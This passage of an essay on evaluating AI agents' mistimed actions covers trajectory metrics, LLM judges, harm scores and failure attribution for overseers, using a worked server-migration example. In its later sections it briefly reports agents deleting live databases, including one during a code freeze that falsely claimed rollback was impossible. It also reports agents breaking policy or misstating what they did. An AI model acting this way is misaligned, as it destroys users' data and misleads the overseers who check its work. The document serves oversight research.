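Any-order match wrongly accepts the early deletion in variant 3. An evaluator who tried only variants 1 and 2 would miss this error and consider the metric perfect.

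Changing the window or the pass mark of the Fractions Skill Score can't fix this, because variants 2 and 3 get the same score at every width. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result, that a linear rule can remove all harmless differences and keep all harmful ones only if no difference belongs to both groups.

The perfect result for Gaia2's method is weak evidence, because the seven arrows were part of the example from the start. A fairer test would use new cases close to the limits, such as a notice just after the switch, a deletion just before it, or a test of the new server only after customers have moved.

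### Damaging plans by known amounts

A test with more cases can show how a score responds as a plan gets worse. *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) started with 4,973 workflows, which are plans with dependencies between the steps. Language models altered them by removing steps, merging steps, or rewording steps without changing the meaning. Each kind of change affected about 10, 30 or 50 percent of a workflow, which gave 44,757 variants.

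The table gives the average results for missing and reworded steps. Graph F1 measures how much of the dependency graph the two workflows share. The judge is GPT-4o, with its marks converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 10% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps, Graph F1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Missing steps, Kendall's tau | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Missing steps, GPT-4o judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
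| Reworded steps, Graph F1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Reworded steps, Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reworded steps, GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Graph F1 falls steadily as more steps go missing. The judge's score drops quickly at first, but it is nearly the same for a workflow missing 30 percent of its steps as for one missing half.

Graph F1 also falls when someone only rewords the steps, because the program pairs steps whose descriptions are similar enough. A heavily reworded step can go unmatched and count as missing.

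The results for Kendall's tau are surprising, since removing steps doesn't change the order of the remaining steps. In the server move, tau was 1 for the plan without a notice. Kanda and colleagues' version apparently lowers the score for missing steps, so two evaluators can both report "Kendall's tau" but treat omissions differently.

Average scores were a poor guide to individual workflows. Kanda and colleagues suggested raising an alert when Graph F1 or a similar score for chains of steps falls below 0.75. That threshold missed 41.6 percent of the workflows that had lost 30 percent of their steps. It also raised a false alarm for 21.5 percent of those in which half the steps had only been reworded. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

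The test doesn't include reordered, repeated or added steps, so it can't show how these scores treat a displaced action. Most of the workflows are also short, with a median of six steps, and the researchers didn't run them to see which changes caused failures. However, the judge is instructed to give 4 points out of 5 to a workflow with one minor step missing and 3 to one with a minor reordering. A judge that follows these instructions will penalize a slightly late step more than a missing one, much as edit distance does.

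The same method could test timing if someone moved one action at a time. In the server move, the score should drop when an action's new position does harm, rather than decline smoothly with distance. The notice can go out one to four places later without harm, but five places later puts it after the switch. Moving the deletion even one place earlier takes the service down.

### Can language models judge the order?

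A language-model judge could in principle recognize which changes of order matter. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges how-to instructions in both valid and dependency-breaking orders. Some judges missed most of the broken orders, while others often changed their verdict on valid ones.

Showing the judge a reference plan doesn't always help. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with a program that scored tool calls on 3,808 tasks. When the judges saw the reference, they agreed with the program least on the order of the calls. Seeing it also reduced overall agreement by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues conclude that these judges follow the reference's order too closely and penalize other orders that work just as well.

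That conclusion needs some caution. The program measures order by matching positions, so it also penalizes equivalent orders, and a judge that disagrees with it may be right. The conclusion gets some support from a further experiment, in which the researchers showed Gemini a reference from a different task. Its average agreement on medium and hard tasks was the same as with the correct reference, which suggests that it wasn't using the reference to check the plan properly.

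Judges should also be tested on both faulty and correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs at a simulated customer-support desk and compared how often a judge flagged each version. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faults in four categories. But these faults didn't change the reply, and the judge flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

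One of the faults Mohammadi describes is a refund without the required eligibility check, but none changes only the order of the steps. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine ways to damage an agent's trajectory, but reordering isn't one of them.

A judge may detect an error but place it at the wrong step. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the step containing a planted error in 58.8 and 57.2 percent of cases, respectively. Most of their wrong answers named a later step, and these were a median of eight steps late. A judge may be detecting the consequences of an error instead of its cause. In variant 3, it might select the switch at step 7, where the service comes back, and miss the deletion that took it down.

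### What to report with a score

Two evaluators can use the same reference plan and still get different results, so anyone who publishes a score for mistimed plans should state:

- which orders of the reference plan are acceptable, and who checked them
- what makes two actions the same, including whether arguments count
- how the program pairs actions and what it does about ties
- how extra and missing actions change the score
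- how much delay the score tolerates, and whether the evaluator chose this before seeing the results
- how the score did on harmless and harmful test cases, separately, including cases that nobody used to design it
- for a language-model judge, which model it was, what instructions and reference it saw, and how often it flagged correct runs

If a result depends on how the program breaks ties, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of values over all optimal correspondences. This range is quick to compute for simple averages, such as the average position of the edits. For scores where it takes too long, they suggest reporting an estimate from a random sample of the tied correspondences, with its margin of error, or drawing no conclusion. In the update example, an evaluator could report that one backup is missing, that the comparison doesn't determine which one, and that the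 agent installed the update without any backup in place.

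## Judging side effects when the timing is wrong

An overseer (a person or program that watches an agent and can stop it) has to judge both the agent's list of actions and their effects, such as the risk of updating without a backup. Bad timing makes the effects harder to judge, because one misplaced effect can look like two problems, and a score that tolerates timing errors can make a harmful effect look trivial.

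### One effect, two alarms

Suppose the overseer of the server move knows what effect each step should have, and raises an alarm whenever an expected effect is missing or an unexpected one occurs. An overseer who compares place by place finds four wrong steps in variant 2 and four in variant 3, which makes eight alarms for each. Lining up the seven actions that kept their order leaves two:

| | Earlier alarm | Later alarm | After pairing | Harm |
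|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 2, later notice | step 1, notice missing | step 4, unexpected notice | one notice, three steps late | none |
| Variant 3, early deletion | step 4, unexpected deletion | step 8, deletion missing | one deletion, three steps early | outage until the switch |

Pairing the two alarms correctly counts one displaced effect in each case, but the overseer can excuse only the notice. The pairing also has to compare details such as recipients. Otherwise, the message to strangers in variant 5 would cancel the alarm about the missing notice.

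An overseer who watches the run live can't always wait for the pair. In variant 3, the alarm about the missing deletion comes at step 8, when the outage is already over. The overseer therefore has to judge an unexpected write action immediately, preferably before the agent carries it out. A missing effect can usually wait until its deadline. The notice is due before the traffic switch, so the overseer can leave the alarm open through step 5 and stop the agent only if it is about to switch traffic without having told the customers. This rule lets variant 2 proceed and stops variant 4 in time.

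### Credit for skill and tolerance of harm

Neighborhood scores and tolerance windows measure skill. An agent that sends a required notice three steps late still chose the right action, and a fair score gives it credit for that. Harm depends on who was affected and on the state of the world at the time, so two timing errors of the same size can have very different results. A high score for near misses is therefore no evidence that they were harmless, and harm should be judged without the tolerance used to score skill.

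I think this argument holds with some qualification, because a correct action taken at the wrong time doesn't always show that the agent had the skill. An agent that deletes the database early may have memorized the list of steps without understanding why the deletion comes near the end. That would be a gap in skill as well as a cause of harm, so even a score that measures only skill should give the deletion less credit than the notice.

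Harm also depends partly on luck. If variant 3 happens at three in the morning, perhaps no customer notices the outage. An overseer who records only actual harm would then pass an agent that will do the same thing at noon. It is better to judge the action by its likely effects, given what the agent could have known.

For some tasks, one score can measure both the agent's punctuality and the user's loss. The harm from a late cab grows with the delay, for example, so a penalty for each minute measures both. Evaluators can't assume this holds for every action.

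An overseer that is strict about harm can also misjudge agents if it counts only harmful actions. An agent that never sends the warning notice takes one action fewer than the reference plan and sends nothing to the wrong people. Unless the overseer also counts the missing warning as harm, an agent that does very little will look safest.

### When the moment decides the harm

Some actions, like the calendar lookup, are harmless at any time. Others do harm if taken before some condition holds, like the deletion before the switch, or after a deadline, like the notice after the switch. How long the harm lasts is a separate matter. An outage ends when the service returns, but a missed warning to customers or a message read by strangers can't be undone.

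A single action can cause several of these kinds of harm, depending on when it happens. The table shows the deletion at different points in the server move, with the other actions kept in order. The last column gives the Fractions Skill Score for the deletion alone, using a seven-step window.

| Deletion at step | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no outage, but the report goes out before the clean-up is finished | 0.86 |
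| 7 | as planned | 1 |
| 6 | outage for one step | 0.86 |
| 5 | outage for two steps | 0.71 |
| 4 | outage for three steps | 0.57 |
| 3 | outage, and permanent loss if the backup turns out to be faulty | 0.43 |
| 2 | permanent loss, because there is nothing left to back up | 0.29 |

The score falls by the same amount for each step the deletion is away from its correct time, while the harm jumps at the switch and again at the backup. Deleting at step 6 or step 8 scores 0.86, although only one takes the service down.

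Reversibility can also change during a run. If the new server has a fault, the company can send traffic back to the old one until the agent deletes the old database. After that, it has to restore the backup. An overseer who can check only a few moments should choose the ones just before the agent removes a way to undo earlier steps.

### Harm that is gone by the end

Many tests check only the final state. AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as Gmail and Venmo, is a careful example. *ProST* (2025) describes it as having 750 tasks that take 9.8 app calls on average, with a program that checks the final database against several handwritten assertions. AppWorld also uses such checks to catch collateral damage, meaning changes that the task gave the agent no reason to make. An agent that pays the right friend but also deletes an unrelated message can fail these checks.

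Such a check finds collateral damage only if the damage lasts until the end of the run, so it misses the outage in variant 3, which is over by then. Michelakis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a banking agent makes a wrong transfer and then reverses it. The final balance is correct, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong place.

The same reasoning makes variant 3 worse than it appears from finished runs alone. Suppose each step has a 2 percent chance of crashing the agent. After the early deletion, the agent still has to load, test and switch, so it crashes before the service returns in $1 - 0.98^3 \approx 6$ percent of runs. In those runs, customers have no service until a person steps in. In the reference plan, a crash at the same point would have left the old server running. A final-state test would record both cases as unfinished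 runs.

Some harm never appears in the recorded state. Michelakis and colleagues describe a farm robot with a moisture sensor that reports only whether a plant has been watered. The robot can give a plant far too much water before the reading changes. Checking the state after every write action would catch the wrong transfer but not the overwatering. It would catch the outage only if the state included whether customers could use the service.

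### Counting harmful calls

CORE, the scoring method from Michelakis and colleagues, includes two measures of harm along the way. A call is harmful if the task's automaton has no arrow for it in the current state. Let $N$ be the number of calls that remain after condensation, numbered from 0, and let $m_k$ be 1 if call $k$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The *harmful-call rate* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_k,$$

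and *prefix criticality* is

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_k\,\beta^k.$$

$\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early harm count for more. Despite its name, a high prefix criticality is good, and a run without harmful calls scores 1. In one published example, an agent sends the same message three times. The two repeats are harmful, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the run scores 0.571.

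Here is the server move, with an automaton that accepts all five valid orders and the same $\beta$:

| | Harmful calls | Harmful-call rate | Prefix criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1, extra lookup | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Variant 2, later notice | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Variant 3, early deletion | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.933 |
| Variant 4, no notice | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.945 |
| Variant 5, wrong recipients | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.471 |

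Unlike final-state tests, both measures separate the harmless variants from the harmful ones. But the number of harmful calls is misleading. In variant 3, the early deletion doesn't advance the automaton, which still requires a deletion after the switch. None comes, so the final report counts as harmful too, and the double penalty appears again in a measure of harm. In variant 4, the missing notice makes the switch, the deletion and the report all count as harmful.

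An example from Michelakis and colleagues has the same problem. A robot arm skips opening its gripper, one of six steps, and is scored as making three harmful calls because every later step is out of place. An incomplete automaton makes the problem much worse. If it allowed only the reference order, the harmless late notice would cause seven of the eight calls to be scored as harmful.

In their tests, the measures did find problems that the final state concealed:

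| Setting | Correct final state (%) | Harmful calls per run | Prefix criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | 100 | 3.10 | 0.526 |
| Web browsing | 100 | 1.23 | 0.863 |
| Validation | 100 | 1.23 | 0.966 |
| File management | 83.3 | 0.48 | 0.985 |
| Writing | 60.4 | 5.69 | 0.559 |

The model with the fewest harmful calls was the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5b, with 0.72 per run. It also made only 1.9 calls per run and often stopped before finishing. GPT-o4-mini, which had the best path correctness, made 1.39 harmful calls per run. A developer who picked a model by its number of harmful calls would have picked the one that did the least work. (All eight models were small even when Michelakis and colleagues ran the tests in 2025.)

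### Is earlier harm worse?

Prefix criticality gives early mistakes more weight because they can spoil everything after them. With $\beta = 0.5$ and eight calls, a harmful call at the start counts 128 times as much as one at the end. An agent that makes seven correct calls and then deletes the new database instead of sending the report therefore gets a nearly perfect score of 0.996, even though it leaves the company with only a backup.

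Some evidence suggests that early mistakes matter more for success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of coding agents, each between 40 and 100 steps long. The decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run. Four runs lost the task within the first five steps, and none lost it only at the last step.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the first errors of failed runs clustered among the earliest and latest steps. Process errors occurred in 36.9 percent of successful runs, so a run with an early error can often still succeed.

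These studies measure whether the agent completes its task, but harm to other people can follow a different pattern. A wrong payment costs the same at step 2 as at step 20, but at step 20 the agent has less time to notice and reverse it. The deletion is worse when it happens earlier, because the outage lasts longer and the backup may not exist yet. I would drop the general weight for position and judge each harmful action by the state in which it happened.

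### Forbidden events and successes that break the rules

An evaluator can also name the harm directly. ToolSandbox, Apple's test with milestones, has a matching list of events that must not occur, which Lu and colleagues call minefields. If $s_+$ is the score for the milestones and $s_-$ the similarity to the forbidden events, the final score is

$$s_+ \quad\text{if } s_- = 0, \qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

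Lu and colleagues use this mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete with the tools it has. In one, GPT-4 had no way to look up the current time, so it made up a time and passed it to a tool that calculates time differences. Calling that tool was forbidden, so the run scored 0.

To forbid actions in a particular order, the evaluator has to define a single event, such as "the agent deletes the old database while customers are still using it". A second event, "the agent switches traffic before customers have a notice", would cover the missing warning. Listing "deletion, then switch" as two forbidden events in sequence would not work, because the published formula averages similarity over the events. The deletion alone would give ½, and even the reference plan would score 0.

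That second event matters because a run can otherwise pass on partial credit. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which still uses ToolSandbox, counts a run as a success if it scores above 0.55. If each of the eight steps in the server move is one milestone, an agent that never sends the notice scores 7/8 and passes.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied a similar all-or-nothing rule to simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. A success counted only if the agent also followed the company's policy, described the policy and the data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered their questions. They call a success corrupt if it fails any of these conditions.

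| | Success (%) | Success without violations (%) | Corrupt share of successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| Shop, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Shop, Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40 | 9 | 78 |

In the shop, the rule reverses the order of Kimi and Mistral. It also lowers the share of shop tasks that GPT-5 completed in all four attempts from 58 to 24 percent.

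GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged for violations and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them, but checking only flagged runs doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. Most of the violations were also unrelated to timing. Forbidden or unauthorized actions made up 24 to 35 percent of the errors in the flagged airline runs, depending on the model, and many of the others were false statements to customers.

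The test itself had a timing flaw. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some runs passed by accident because of this.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all violations alike and suggest weighting them by risk. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, used a similar approach for a simulated self-driving car, with penalties from 1 to 3 points. The penalty is 2 points for rolling past a stop sign, and 3 points for either driving 20 miles per hour or more over the speed limit or entering a closed street.

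Failing to stop for pedestrians also carries a penalty of 3, so a plan that drives through people crossing the road scores the same as one that takes a closed street at legal speed. Tummala and Inclezan chose the scale only as an illustration, and they note that they later refine the pedestrian penalty. But any short scale will have this problem, and adding up the points lets several small faults outweigh one disaster. I'd keep the absolute prohibition for irreversible harm and use graded penalties for the rest.

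### How far an action can slip

Checking a prohibition doesn't show how close an agent came to breaking it. Engineers who check control systems measure this with temporal robustness, which is how far events can shift in time before they break a rule. It comes from signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The first version, from 2010, shifts a whole recording earlier or later until the verdict changes.

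An agent's run is a series of separate events, and Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, adapted the idea to these. Suppose a response has to come between $a$ and $b$ time units after a request, with $a$ above 0. If the request comes at $t_i$ and the response at $t_j$, the margin is

$$\min(t_j - t_i - a,\ \ t_i + b - t_j).$$

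In one example, the request comes at time 5 and the response must come 10 to 20 units later, between times 15 and 25. A response at 16 has a margin of 1, one at 22 has a margin of 3, and one at 20, in the middle of the window, has a margin of 5. All three obey the rule. A response at 28 would break the rule by three units, giving it a margin of −3.

For the server move, the simplest margin is the number of places an action can move while the others keep their order. The notice can move four places, to just before the switch, while the deletion has a margin of zero because it can't move any earlier in the plan.

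Clock times make the margins more precise. Suppose the notice goes out on Monday at 9:00, the switch happens on Tuesday at 12:00, and the deletion follows at 12:30. The notice can then be up to 27 hours late. If the company has promised a full day's warning, $a$ is 24 hours and the notice can be only 3 hours late. The deletion can come up to 30 minutes early.

That half hour is less safe than it looks, because the switch can move too. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) distinguishes between shifting everything together and shifting each part separately. In its example, two waves must stay close to each other during a certain period. The rule still holds when both waves shift together by 12 time units, but only up to 3 units when they shift separately.

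If the whole server move starts an hour late, the deletion still follows the switch. But if the switch can be late while the deletion is early, each can be off by at most about 15 minutes. A deletion on a fixed timer is especially risky, since a switch that takes 31 minutes longer than planned would cause an outage even if the agent did nothing early. GitLab's practice of leaving the old server in place makes this margin much wider.

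The direction of the shift also matters. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) keeps separate margins for events that move earlier and later. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers only delays, because they are more common in practice. Considering only delays would be enough for the notice, but not for the deletion, which is dangerous only if it happens too early.

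Silvetti and colleagues tested whether a larger margin makes a run more reliable. They took three drone flights with margins of 5, 3 and 1 and added random errors to the times. With a typical error of 2 units, the flights still met their schedule in 86, 79 and 44 percent of cases, respectively. With a typical error of 6, the figures were 17, 16 and 14 percent, so the margin made little difference.

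Their guarantee covers only shifts that keep the events in the same order, so an evaluator still needs the dependency graph. A margin also measures how much room is left before a rule breaks, not how bad breaking it would be, so a notice and a deletion that each miss their limit by one minute both have a margin of −1.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. The agent told him he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit then announced that it would separate live databases from those used for development.

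The deletion wasn't strictly a displaced action, since Lemkin never wanted the agent to delete that database. But the freeze shows that permission can depend on the date. Editing code was the agent's normal work the week before the freeze and a violation during it. A reference plan without clock times can't express this, but an overseer can enforce it with one rule that blocks all write actions until the freeze ends. The false statement about the rollback could also have done lasting harm, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

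The order of actions mattered more directly in the 2026 deletion of a course platform's database, which alexeyondata recounts. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The work began without the right file, so Terraform created duplicates of existing resources. While removing these duplicates, the agent loaded an older file that also listed the live course platform, then ran the command that removes everything listed in the file.

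If the agent had run that command before loading the older file, Terraform would have had no record of the platform to delete. Loading a file and removing duplicates are both ordinary steps, so an overseer who compared only their names with a plan might have approved both. The overseer had to check what the command would remove at that moment to see the danger. This check takes little effort because Terraform can list what it will remove before it acts.

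Both owners got their data back. A test of the final state, run a week later, would have found two working databases.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After an incident, an overseer wants to know which step caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a *decisive error* as a mistake that, if corrected, would have let the failed run succeed, provided the later steps adapted to the correction. If a run has several such errors, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the 184 failed runs in their dataset, Who&When, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

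This definition fits mistimed actions poorly. Variant 3 passes an outcome test, so it has no decisive error. Variant 4 fails, but the agent was allowed to start with the backup and could have sent the notice at any point before the switch. The omission becomes an error only when the agent switches traffic. One annotator might reasonably mark that step, and another might mark the start of the run, where the reference plan has the notice.

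*Failure as a Process* (2026) handles this better by recording when the decisive error occurs, when the agent passes the point after which it never recovers, and when the first sign of trouble becomes visible. In one of its examples, these come at steps 4, 7 and 14, so an overseer who waits for a visible sign intervenes seven steps too late to save the run. Sometimes there is no visible sign. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a failure silent if the last step of the failed run looks correct.

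Language models are still poor at finding the exact step. The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder part of Who&When, which consists of 58 runs of a hand-designed system. The tolerance is how many steps off an answer can be and still count as correct.

| | Exact | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole run at once (%) | 4.4 | 12.1 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (%) | 7.9 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 33.6 |
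| FALAT with DeepSeek V3.2 (%) | 29.1 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 49.1 |
| FALAT with MiniMax 2.5 (%) | 25.9 | 32.8 | 37.9 | 53.4 |

The GPT-4o results come from the original 2025 study. The others come from *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which traces dependencies between steps and assesses whether fixing a suspected step would have saved the run. Tolerance changes the ranking in both pairs. GPT-4o finds the exact step more often when it reads one step at a time, but it gets within five steps more often when it reads the whole run. A tolerance of five covers up to 11 steps, which is most of a short run, and the shortest runs here have only five steps.

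Finding the exact step is harder in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 labeled failed runs that average 156 steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FALAT found the exact step in only 2.8 percent of them. The benchmark's own method found it in 24.1 percent and came within five steps in 37.4 percent. On a sample of 200 runs, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 30 percent with the same method.

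People also found it hard to choose the right step. Two annotators who labeled the same run independently chose the same step in 40.3 percent of cases and came within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent. They were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1 percent. A program's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the official label, although experts settled the disagreements before the labels became final.

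Scoring can blame the wrong step because later steps inherit the damage from an earlier error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that these later steps can look worse than the step that caused the damage, and corrects for this by passing blame back along estimated dependencies between steps.

LongRCA Bench also excludes errors that the agent repaired before the end. That makes sense for explaining why a task failed, but it leaves out the early deletion, whose outage ends with the switch. An overseer who wants to find temporary harm needs labels that mark when each harm began and ended, whether or not the task succeeded. For the server move, the overseer would search the log for the moment customers lost the service, then look at the write action just before it.
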